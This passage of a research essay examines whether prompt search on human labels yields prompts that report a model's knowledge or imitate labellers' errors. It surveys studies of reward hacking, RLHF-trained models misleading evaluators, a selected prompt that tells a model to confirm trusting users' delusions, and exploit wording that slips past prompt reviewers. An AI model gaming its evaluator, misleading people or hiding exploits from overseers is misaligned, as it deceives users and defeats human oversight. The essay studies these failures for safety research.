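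There is also evidence that models are bad at answering like someone who knows less. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with Norwegian primary-school pupils on a reading test. The pupils got 68.7% of the answers right. GPT-5.4, told to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 who might make mistakes, got 97.4%. More capable models tended to imitate the pupils less well. The gap narrowed when the model first extracted a limited number of facts from the text and then answered from those alone, but this restricts the information the model receives, which rewording the persona would not do.

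The problem also appears in ratings that have no right answer. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models play survey respondents who had never heard of an obscure product or organisation. To test whether the models' knowledge still affected the ratings, they paired each real item with an invented one of similar form, such as "psyllium husk" and "Psyllyer humb". When asked, the simulated respondents never claimed to know the real items they had been told were unfamiliar. Yet they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale. In household chemicals, they rated real items with a bad record 0.57 points lower. The comparison relies on the invented names being a fair match, and the researchers had no human ratings to compare with the results. Still, the results suggest that a prompt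 can make a model claim ignorance convincingly without removing the effect of its knowledge.

Evidence that simulating a rater takes extra skill is weaker. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models with public weights on stories in which a character may hold a false belief. The best model scored 74.5%, against about 82.7% for people. These scores show that tracking another person's belief is hard, but the experiment did not test whether it is harder than giving the true answer.

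Careful prompting can improve the imitation. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, found that models remembered more than people even when told to imitate them, but that better prompts and a component that compacts earlier text made the models forget more like people do. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) found that asking for a low-performing character noticeably reduced the accuracy of most models, but not of OpenAI's o1. A prompt search might find prompts that produce better imitations than the ones researchers have written by hand.

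When every label is correct and both prompts fit, however, reproducing human mistakes doesn't raise a prompt's score, so the search won't build up to an elaborate imitation. It will find a human-belief prompt only if simple, common prompts already make the model answer with human beliefs. The evidence suggests that, in current assistants, this is more likely for widespread misconceptions than for mistakes that come from limited attention or memory. None of these experiments ran a search on tied prompts and then tested the winner on cases where human beliefs and the model's knowledge differ, so they don't show how often each kind of prompt would win.

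### Prompts that do not mention people

The problem is obvious in a prompt that asks for the reviewer's verdict, but harder to recognise in one that only implies a reviewer. Such a prompt might begin "You are a developer checking a colleague's code before lunch", or contain four worked examples that end with "Looks fine to me". Even if all four verdicts are true and a person checking them finds no errors, the style of the examples could still lead the model to continue as a hurried colleague would.

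A soft prompt has no text to read. Two soft prompts could produce the same answers on every labelled question, even if one draws out the model's best answer and the other draws out the reviewer's.

The mismatch between wording and behaviour also occurs in the opposite direction. Although the instruction to answer as a Norwegian pupil explicitly refers to a person with limited knowledge, it led GPT-5.4 to give answers much closer to the truth than to the pupils' answers.

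### Would it help to ask for a superhuman expert?

Starting the search from an instruction such as "Answer as a superhuman expert would" may not solve the problem, because the instruction could bring out a human idea of an expert. Models have learned about superhuman experts mostly from people's stories about brilliant minds and speculation about what they might say.

Suppose a trusted person tampers with the vault's camera using one of a hundred software weaknesses that people could think of, and then labels the result truthfully. If an ordinary observer doesn't think of that weakness, a reporter that simulates the observer will get the label wrong. But Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that simulates an observer who patiently checks all hundred. It would match these labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

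By analogy, the expert instruction should help with the hotel code, because a careful expert would check for clock changes. It might not help when the model has information that no human expert would use.

Experiments with ordinary expert personas give modest support. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that telling a model it was an expert in the subject usually improved its accuracy or made no significant difference. Depending on the model and the type of expert, accuracy fell significantly on between 0% and 22% of tasks. The worst result came from a Gemma model told it was an expert in a very narrow field. All the tasks had answers that people could verify, so the experiment doesn't show what happens beyond human knowledge.

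Training can give such an instruction a more definite meaning. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge one-digit additions, with rewards that partly favoured agreeing with the user. Each training prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. They then asked the model to answer for an evaluator stricter than any in training. It wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Results varied widely, and three of nine runs failed to learn the distinction. The method changes the weights, so the result doesn't show that the instruction would work on a frozen model. The test also extrapolated only to an evaluator who can add single digits, not to one who knows more than any person.

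### When no prompt draws the knowledge out

A truth-reporting prompt may not exist, although the discussion so far has assumed that one does. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) informally summarises earlier research on soft prompts as requiring that a new task not be too different from those in the model's training, so that the weights already contain what is needed to perform it. A model might use a fact to make predictions without having learned to express that fact in words. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example from biology, where a network that predicts how a protein folds could be much easier to train than one that can explain why it folds that way.

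Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that written prompts of reasonable length can't make a fixed transformer, the type of network behind most language models, solve every task. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, and a long enough list of questions has more possible answer keys than there are prompts. This doesn't prove that the true answers are among those no such prompt can produce.

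Even if a suitable prompt exists, a search may miss it. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best written prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They also show that the labelled set must be larger than the prompt is long for a prompt's performance on that set to carry over reliably to new questions. This guarantee covers only new questions of the same kind, so it applies equally to a human-belief prompt that fits the labels.

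If the model gives a wrong answer under the chosen prompt, the user can't tell from the answer alone whether the model lacked the information, the search missed the right prompt, or no such prompt existed. Retraining might make the information available, but training on the same labels would leave the same ambiguity.

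## Do language models given human labels reproduce the humans' mistakes?

The human-belief prompt reliably outscores the truth-reporting prompt only if people make predictable mistakes and the model gives the mistaken answers when that raises the score. A direct test would start with questions that people predictably get wrong and check that the model can answer them correctly. It would then reward the model for matching people's labels and check whether it repeated their mistakes on new questions. The best-known experiments on wrong labels each do part of this, but in most of them the mistakes come from deliberately scrambling the labels or from a weaker model, not from people.

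### Three ways to match a wrong label

If labellers make random mistakes, a model may memorise the wrong labels it has seen. But it can't learn from them which new questions people will get wrong, so its best prediction of a new label is still the true answer.

If human labelers regularly miss the same type of fault, such as one that involves clock changes, a model can learn to give the same wrong answers. Only this case is human simulation in the strict sense, because the model predicts the labelers' answer, h(x), and reports it.

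Persuasion is different again, because the evaluator sees the answer before judging it. The model's reward then depends on

Pr[approve | x, a]

where a is the answer, along with any argument for it. A model can raise this probability by arguing well for an answer that the evaluator would never have reached alone, so it needn't predict h(x) at all.

### Wrong labels inside a prompt

The simplest way to expose a model to wrong labels is to put them in its worked examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 examples of a text classification task, with labels that were either all right or all wrong. They made the wrong labels by rotating the classes consistently within each prompt, so that every sport might be labelled "animal". Across 14 datasets, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, scored 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with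 rotated ones, after correcting for any general bias towards one label.

GPT-J was picking up the rule, not just making more errors. On tasks with more than two classes, it chose the label that the rotation predicted about twice as often after 40 examples as with none. Rotated labels lowered accuracy by 28 points and random labels by 15, while a prompt in which half the labels were correct lowered it by 12. Forty examples may be too few for a model to average out the noise.

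A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Halawi and colleagues read off predictions at intermediate layers to find out whether the model had the right answer at some stage. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar under correct and rotated labels until about the 13th layer and then diverged. Removing the layers after the 16th raised accuracy under rotated labels from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered accuracy under correct labels only from 65.5% to 64.0%. The researchers traced part of the effect to attention heads, which bring information forward from earlier text. Some heads in late layers copied the labels of similar examples, and removing five of them closed 39% of the accuracy gap on average.

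These results only partly fit the researchers' conjecture that the model has the right answer and then overrides it. An accuracy of 47.7% is still far below GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels. In the larger GPT-NeoX, cutting the late layers raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the margin of error.

Rotating the classes is also not much like a human mistake. If every positive review in a prompt is labeled "negative", the model could reasonably treat this as an instruction to swap the two words. It would then be following the user's convention without misjudging the reviews. Halawi and colleagues cite a case closer to human error, in which Codex, a model that writes code, was more likely to produce vulnerable code when the programmer's code in the prompt was vulnerable.

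This tendency matters for searches that choose worked examples. If a label is wrong, a run can score well by giving the same wrong answer. A method that reuses successful runs as examples, such as MIPROv2, may then put that answer in the prompt for the model to follow.

Newer models do not always copy the labels they see. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o on labelling the emotions in short texts. The researchers put the test question, already labelled, among 5 to 75 examples and then asked for its label. They proposed treating a failure to copy the label as a sign that the label might be wrong, so they considered it good if a model copied random labels less often than reference ones. But the right emotion is partly a matter of opinion, so a failure to copy may show only that the model would have chosen a different label.

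### Copying a weaker supervisor

In training, a model can see thousands of labels, which gives it a better chance to learn a labeller's habits. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this with models from the GPT-4 family. A small model, standing in for people, labelled a set of questions, and a larger model trained on those labels. Because the researchers had the true answers, they could measure how much the small model's mistakes held the larger one back. They called the measure the performance gap recovered:

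PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, "supervisor" is the small model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on true labels. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means the mistakes in the labels didn't lower its accuracy. On 22 language tasks, the largest models trained this way often had a PGR above 0.5. The PGR was usually about 0.1 when the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred.

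The students did pick up some of the supervisor's mistakes. They often agreed with the supervisor on more questions than it got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share wrong answers on at least 10% of questions, so the student repeats at least a third of the supervisor's errors. Some of this overlap would occur without any copying, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another.

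The change in the student's accuracy during training is better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. The student appears to have learned the task first and the supervisor's errors afterwards.

Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. The researchers warned that this result may not carry over to human labels. Early training on human writing gives models practice in predicting human errors but not those of a smaller model, so the experiment may understate how readily they would copy people's mistakes.

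The researchers therefore ran further tests that controlled how easy the mistakes were to imitate. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal features for a set of science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In another version, the researchers placed the errors at random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. Both versions had the same number of errors, so the difference came from whether the student could predict them.

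They made imitation even easier by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" After fine-tuning, which is further training of the model's weights, the average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 without the added sentence. The student had learned to repeat the opinion stated in the question, so it could copy the supervisor's mistakes without having to predict them, and it gained almost nothing from its own knowledge. The same could happen in a prompt search if the labelled questions already contained the labellers' views, for example if code for review came with the author's assurance that it works.

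The study also tested weak labels without any training, by prompting models with five examples labelled by the weak supervisor on each of seven tasks. Here too, the wrong labels did harm, and the models did worse than with five correctly labelled examples. But the largest models did at least as well as they did after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. The researchers still expected prompting to be less reliable for future systems. Their intuition was that a prompt with examples encourages a model to predict human text, while fine-tuning encourages it to output its own knowledge. If so, prompt search is more exposed to the human-belief problem than training is, but they did not test this.

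It is also unclear how much the students knew before training. The ceiling measures what a model can do after training on true labels, and that training may have taught it new things. For the largest models, prompting with five correct examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks, so these models probably had much of the knowledge already. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats this as the central issue and argues that anyone trying to improve weak labels should check whether the strong model already knows the answer.

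### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

There is less direct evidence about human mistakes in training data than citations sometimes suggest. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) write that training on human labels can lead models to imitate mistakes a human would make. For this, they cite *Critique Fine-Tuning*, in which Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models of about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 answers from educational and quiz websites. According to that paper, over half of the answers were wrong.

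Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 37.4% to 20.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, its score fell from 85.4% to 59.5%. Training the same model on 50,000 answers that GPT-4o had judged correct gave an average of 38.2%, slightly above its original average. The model had solved most of the GSM8K problems before training, so it must have been able to solve many that it later got wrong.

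The experiment is good evidence that bad answers can damage a capable model, but weak evidence that the model learns to predict human error. The results give only accuracy, so they don't show whether the model made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers. It might have learned their errors, or it might have picked up a careless way of setting out its working that led to new ones. A sister model with extra mathematical training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fell only from 37.8% to 35.1% on the same data. The answers were also not purely human, since language models had extracted and refined them. The error rate is uncertain too, as GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct when it reviewed a set derived from the same data.

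*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports similar damage in mathematics from wrong labels, though again the labels came from weaker models.

To detect imitation, researchers need to compare where errors fall as well as count them. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) does this for XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained to mark names in text using labels from a large language model. On test data, the large model had also made an error in 78.9% of the places where XLM-RoBERTa missed a name, 81.1% of those where it marked only part of a name, and 55.1% of those where it assigned the wrong type. XLM-RoBERTa therefore seems to have reproduced the large model's errors about what to mark more than its errors about types.

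Part of the overlap may come from passages that are hard for both models, and there is no reason to think XLM-RoBERTa had better answers that it failed to give. Repeating the comparison with human labellers, using only questions the model could answer correctly before training, would come much closer to testing for a human simulator.

### Rewarding a model for human approval

Real people judged the answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains one model to predict human judgements and then trains another to produce outputs that the first scores highly. In this paper, LLaMA-2-7B answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. A second model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote programs.

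For the passages, the reward came from a model trained either on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, or on human judgements of arguments about these passages. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train such a model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Afterwards, 35 people judged the answers about passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program.

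| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4.

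Wen and colleagues also trained both models with an oracle reward, which depended only on whether the answer was correct or the program passed every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people approved increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. For the passages, evaluators often said they were unsure, because this training had not made the explanations more convincing. The comparison suggests that flaws in the original rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more persuasive.

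In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the main findings. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected these bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected code, the rise in approval is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people.

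Even if the figures are correct, the results on passages mainly show persuasion. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers, which changed what the evaluators believed.

It is also unclear whether the model knew that it was wrong. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. If the model never saw the passage, it was often arguing for a guess. But the paper also describes arguments that quote the passage, so the summary may be incomplete. A commenter on the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, mentioned that an AI model had found truncated inputs in the code, but the commenter had not checked this.

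The programming task comes closer to the human simulator, because the evaluators relied on a habit that a model could learn. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and tended to approve programs that passed. The researchers imitated this habit with a reward based on two easy tests. The reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. The correlation between different evaluators' verdicts was 0.63.

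In one example, the trained model's program passed all the tests that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to read, which made its fault easier to find.

These correlations are the experiments' most direct evidence that people's mistakes can be regular enough to predict. But the researchers found the rule by watching the evaluators and then built it into the reward, so the model did not have to discover it. Some of the programs behind the correlation may also have come from the disputed training, which rewarded programs for passing exactly those two tests. And a model that writes a faulty program may be unable to write a correct one. To show that the model was imitating human judgement that conflicted with its own, the researchers would also have had to ask it whether the program was correct.

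## What happens when prompts are optimised against a flawed evaluator, and can a reader see it?

When training teaches a model to exploit its evaluator, the exploit is stored in the weights, where it is hard to read. Prompt search doesn't change the weights, so anything it learns about the evaluator has to go into the prompt. A person could then read the prompt, find the exploit and delete it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this idea in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, using three rewards they had deliberately made exploitable.

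### Three flawed rewards

For each reward, they used GEPA to write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before every question. They also trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the models' weights.

One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Half the questions included a hint that suggested a wrong answer. The reward favoured the hinted answer when there was one and the correct answer when there wasn't. If the questions were yes/no, this would match the running example with a misleading share of 50%. The truth-reporting prompt would agree with 50% of the labels, and a prompt that reproduced the wrong answers would agree with 95%.

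In another task, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, such as a suspicion that their tiles were tracking them. Each user came with notes from past conversations, which showed whether they had followed an AI's advice without question or checked it. The reward was higher for agreeing with the trusting users, so a model could score better by working out which users were gullible and confirming their delusions.

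The last task was to build chains of words such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", in which each neighbouring pair comes from a familiar phrase. The model also had to criticise its own chain, and a language model read the criticism before grading the links. Admitting that a link was weak could lead the grader to reject it, so insisting that every link was sound tended to earn a higher reward.

### What the selected prompts contained

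Biddulph and Carroll checked whether the prompts that GEPA selected described the exploit, and whether the RL-trained models mentioned it in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In all three tasks, a significant majority of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit, while RL-trained models with similar rates of exploitation mentioned it less consistently.

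One prompt from the task with trusting users sets out the whole procedure, starting with an instruction to look through the notes for signs of how the user handles advice. It tells the model to treat users who consult doctors or lawyers, or who cross-check facts, as sceptics and debunk their suspicions. It tells the model to treat users who act on advice "without review" as believers and say that their suspicions are true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced technology. The RL-trained models only sometimes acknowledged in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's delusion, and very rarely mentioned that they were treating trusting users differently.

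The tasks Biddulph and Carroll chose favoured prompts in this comparison, because a model can exploit the reward in these tasks without reasoning about it first. They note that exploits in programming usually need planning, which makes them easier to detect in the chain of thought. Reading prompts may therefore have less of an advantage there.

Prompt search also exploited the evaluator less than RL did. On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Showing GEPA sample answers from an RL-trained model narrowed the gap, even without that model's reasoning. But a prompt that earns less reward than the trained model may not show a reader everything the model learned.

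### Deleting the exploit

The researchers then had a language model remove the exploitative instructions from each prompt and keep the rest. Exploitation generally became less frequent, and the reward used in the search fell. The true reward, which measured what the researchers wanted, generally rose. The prompts had evidently also contained useful advice, and the editing kept enough of it to improve the result.

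They illustrate this with a shortened version of the prompt about sceptics and believers. After they removed the classification of users, the prompt contained little more than the phrase "There is no scientific evidence", a suggestion to cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue, and an instruction to give professional-sounding advice such as seeking therapy. This example combines two kinds of editing that the experiments kept separate.

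The edited prompt suits a task in which every user's idea is false or speculative, but it would be a bad prompt for someone who had found a real tracking device. Removing an exploit stops the model from flattering trusting users, but the remaining instructions are still not a request for the truth.

### How close is this to reporting human belief?

The hinted questions come closest. The model could presumably answer many of them correctly, yet GEPA found prompts that led it to give the hinted answer. This supports one step in the argument about human labels, that when labels reward worse answers, a search will find prompts that make a frozen model give them in place of its better ones. But the wrong answer was already in the question, so the model didn't have to predict what anyone would think. The same was true in OpenAI's experiment that added the supervisor's opinion to each question.

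The trusting users did have false beliefs, and repeating them earned a higher reward, but here too the beliefs appeared in the conversation. The reviewer who overlooks the clock change in the hotel code gives the model no such clue, so the model would have to work out what the reviewer would miss. The word chains test persuasion, because the grader reads the model's argument before deciding.

Another difference is that Biddulph and Carroll built the flaws into the rewards and made sure that exploiting them always raised the score. Their experiment therefore can't show which prompt a search would find when prompts score equally, the case that mainly concerns Christiano and colleagues.

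No published experiment appears to have tested the human-belief case directly by running a prompt search on real people's mistaken labels.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working system whose revised prompt copied the vocabulary an AI judge favoured. The share of the system's explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Although the judge was a language model, not a person, and the case was not a controlled experiment, it shows that a search can raise a prompt's score by imitating an evaluator's wording alone.

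In another of Wahi's cases, corrupted labels led the search to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. This is closer to the effect of human mistakes, because following a correct rule lowers the score whenever the label is wrong. The prompt got worse without gaining any suspicious text, so a reader would have had to compare it with an earlier version to notice the missing rules.

### What can a reader catch?

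A reader can easily spot an instruction such as "Give the answer the reviewer is likely to approve", or a prompt that includes the answers to the questions the model will be asked. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) altered a model's activations directly, then searched for a prompt that would produce the same response without the alteration. GEPA typically wrote a prompt that showed the model part of the target response and asked the model to repeat it. This failed to reproduce the response naturally, but the trick was obvious to a reader of the prompt.

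Less obvious cases produce false alarms. *PrefPO* (2026), which introduces another method of prompt search, used a language model to flag prompts that seemed to game their evaluation. The model flagged 86% of prompts from a method called TextGrad, 37% of those from PrefPO, and 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts. One of these original prompts asked for business ideas for developing regions and specified a response in English. The model treated the language requirement as a possible exploit because the evaluation had no rule about language, though a person might have included it to be clear.

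When a reader finds nothing wrong with a prompt, how reassuring that is depends mainly on what share of bad prompts the reader catches. Suppose half of the prompts a search might select are human-belief prompts, and the reader wrongly flags 13% of the truth-reporting ones. If the reader also flags 80% of the human-belief prompts, a prompt that passes has about a 19% chance of being one. If the reader flags only 30% of them, the chance is about 45%, barely below the initial 50%.

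There are several reasons to expect the lower figure.

#### The model may already do it

A search adds instructions to change what a model does, so the prompt need not mention an exploit that the model uses without being told to. Biddulph and Carroll saw this in an early version of the word chains. They had asked for a "ruthlessly critical" assessment of each phrase, but the model often wrote no criticism, even before the search began. They had to demand a list of possible faults to get honest behaviour that the search could then undo.

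The same could happen with human belief. If a model already repeats a common misconception in answer to a plain question, then "Answer the question" is a human-belief prompt for that misconception, and a reader could not tell this from its wording.

A limited change can also cause a large failure if the model's bad behaviour is already common, as Wahi shows with a numerical illustration. The model has five possible outputs, one of which is worthless but already makes up half of what it produces. The evaluator wrongly scores that output 0.90. A rule with a single adjustable strength, standing in for a prompt, can raise that output's share to about 92%. The evaluator's average score then rises from 0.75 to 0.87, while the true average falls from 0.31 to 0.04. Real prompts don't follow such a simple rule, so the figures don't show how often this happens.

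#### Harmless-looking wording can have an effect

In a few cases in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, the language model that edited the prompts deleted the main description of the exploit but left wording that still caused some of it. For some of the hinted questions, the hint was a fake computer script that appeared to grade the answers. A prompt beginning "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the script's answer more often, though the prompt contains no instruction to copy anything. With the trusting users, a request for jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support the user's delusion with pseudoscience. Examples of the exploit can also cause it without any explanation.

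Exploitation was still less frequent than under the unedited prompts. The researchers think a person could probably notice odd passages like these and consider what they do. That seems reasonable for a grading script in a prompt about general knowledge. A phrase that fits the task, such as "Keep the review brief", is harder to notice and might lead a model to check less.

A reader can therefore inspect a prompt's wording but has to test the prompt to learn its effect. Wahi similarly distinguishes reviewing a change to a prompt from reviewing the resulting outputs. Limiting the number of edits doesn't remove the need for testing, since one edit can replace a large block of text and a single line can change a model's behaviour considerably.

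#### The reader may share the mistake

In the experiments on trusting users, anyone reading the prompt could tell that encouraging delusions was wrong. Human-belief prompts are harder to judge because people don't recognise the mistakes as mistakes.

Suppose the search for a prompt to review hotel software settles on "Treat every day as 24 hours long". A reviewer who has forgotten about clock changes would probably approve this instruction and might even consider it helpful. The instruction is easy to read, but the reviewer misses the error because of the same oversight that made the labels wrong. A second reader with different knowledge might catch it, but adding readers won't help if they all share the blind spot.

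#### Some wording fits both behaviours

A search could select the prompt "Answer carefully, as an expert reviewer would" because it draws out the model's knowledge or because it makes the model imitate reviewers. A reader can't tell from the wording which the model will do, because "would" can describe how reviewers actually answer or how they ideally should.

Changing the instruction to "Answer correctly" removes the mention of the reviewer, but the model may still take "correctly" to mean matching an answer key that people wrote. A reader can't tell from the wording what either prompt does. Finding out requires testing both on questions where the correct answer is known and differs from the one people would give.

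*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an earlier paper by Wahi, reports that an exploit passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis set, compared with 68.1% for a clean run. As a related check for cheating, the paper proposes canary cases, which are test questions that no honest system can pass. Such a question might have a deliberately inappropriate reference answer, so a pass suggests that the system has seen the hidden labels. But a canary with an arbitrary wrong answer would not expose a human-belief prompt, because a person wouldn't give that answer either.

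#### Soft prompts have nothing to read

All of this assumes that the prompt is made of words. A soft prompt is made of vectors, and replacing each one with the nearest word gives a different prompt that may not have the same effect. Anyone who plans to check prompts by reading them should therefore search over text, even if a soft prompt scores higher.

### Letting people use the text instead

Reading a prompt is a limited check because a person judges the words but the model determines their effect. Imitative generalisation is a proposal to have people do both. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains it with photographs of dogs. People who don't know the breeds have one set of correctly labelled photographs and want to label a second set. Every husky in the first set is on snow, but some in the second are on grass.

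A network trained on the first set might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that it is whatever appears above a lot of white pixels. Both rules fit the labelled photographs, but only the first works when the dog is on grass. A person would think the second rule absurd. *Notes on Learning the Prior* traces the idea to Christiano's view that neural networks start from the "wrong universal prior", meaning they favour different explanations from the ones people would find likely.

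Imitative generalisation uses the human preference directly. Let z be a text, such as a guide to dog breeds. The search looks for the z that maximises

log P_H(z) + Σᵢ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P_H(z) is how plausible people find the text, and P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person given z would assign to the label yᵢ for the photograph xᵢ. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for a prior over prompts, but both probabilities now come from people instead of the model. The two rules fit the photographs equally well, so if people find the rule about white pixels a thousandth as plausible as the one about fluffy dogs, the white-pixel rule scores lower by log 1,000, or about 6.9.

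Asking people about every possible text would be impossible, so one model would learn to predict how plausible people find a text, and another would learn to predict the labels they would give when using that text. The search would use these predictions to find the best z. People would then use that z to label some of the second set, and a model would learn to imitate them and label the rest.

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built a system with a similar scoring rule. A language model proposed explanations in plain English, and the system weighed each by its fit to the examples and by a prior estimated from human data. The system could predict people's judgements about concepts involving numbers and sets, which suggests that the calculation is workable for simple concepts. But Ellis wanted to predict people, so reproducing an error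 that people share would count as a success. The experiment also didn't test whether such explanations could help people label questions that were previously too hard for them.

### How this differs from prompting a model with z

If someone gave the finished guide to dog breeds to a language model as a prompt, the model might respond to it differently than a person would. It might be influenced by the guide's style, as the model above was by the mention of a grading script, or it might ignore the guide and rely on the snow. In imitative generalisation, by contrast, the text has an effect only through the people who read it.

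A prompt chosen on easy questions has to keep working on hard ones that nobody can check. In imitative generalisation, people with z can answer a random sample of the hard questions, so the model can learn to imitate them on the same kind of questions it will face. If it imitates them badly, checking a further sample will reveal this. The risk then lies in the quality of z rather than in how the model behaves on hard questions.

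The final model is still a human simulator, but it simulates a better-informed person. The answer a person would give to question x after studying z is h_z(x). Without z, the hotel reviewer answers yes to the question about the code. If z contains a reminder that some days have 23 or 25 hours, the reviewer may answer no, which is also the model's best answer. Imitative generalisation succeeds if z contains enough of what the model knows to make h_z(x) equal to t(x) on the hard questions.

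A search will favour the reminder about clocks only if it improves predictions of the labels. If all the labelled stays are in June, it makes no difference. If the labels come from reviewers who missed the problem in March, the reminder makes the predictions worse. A text that tells readers to count every day as 24 hours would fit those labels better, and people would probably find it plausible. Imitative generalisation therefore helps to choose between explanations that fit good data equally well, but it doesn't correct predictable mistakes in the labels. It works better with labels that record what actually happened, such as the number of nights on a hotel's registration cards, because z is then fitted to the facts rather than to a reviewer's opinion of them.

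Editing an optimised prompt is a weaker version of the same idea. The person who deletes an absurd instruction applies human judgement after the search has finished, to the one prompt it returned. In imitative generalisation, human judgement affects which text the search returns.

### When z is too large or too strange

A guide to dog breeds might fit in a few pages, but much of what a large model knows would need more space. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, to read a z of 100 million words once. They would then have to find the passages that matter for each question and work out what follows from them.

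Other models could help by finding passages, summarising them and explaining their consequences. But people would then depend on answers they can't check. A helper might explain what z really implies, or give whatever explanation people would accept. This is the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator again, with z in place of the predictor's knowledge.

People may also find a strange but true explanation less plausible than a familiar false one. Good data can overcome this. Suppose people consider the true text a million times less plausible than the false one, which puts it about 13.8 behind in natural log units. If a person using the true text gives each label a probability of 95%, and a person using the false text gives each label 50%, the true text gains about 0.64 per label and scores higher after 22 labels. But if both texts fit the labelled data equally well,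 the true text stays behind. Human judgement has the most influence in these ties, and it is least reliable on unfamiliar subjects.

The search could also exploit the model that predicts plausibility. The search scores far more texts than people could read, so it may find one that the model rates highly but people would reject, or one that persuades people with a bad argument. People can catch the first kind by reading the winning text, if it is short enough, but they would miss the second.

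These difficulties may be why the proposal has remained mostly theoretical. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says the original descriptions were very general and left many details open. One reader, commenting on it, writes that if a system has some knowledge people can interpret and other information they can't, either the gap between the two has to be small enough to fit within the available safety margins, or something like a solution to ELK has to ensure that the system acts only on the interpretable part.

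## Would better or more carefully chosen labels solve it?

Reading the chosen prompt can catch a problem only after the search has produced it. Changing the labels might prevent it, because the human-belief prompt reliably scores higher only when the labels repeat people's mistakes.

### Keeping only the labels that are certainly right

In the running example, misleading questions made up 10% of the set and the human-belief prompt led by 9 points. If the user removes all the misleading questions, each prompt agrees with 95% of the remaining labels, so the search may return either one.

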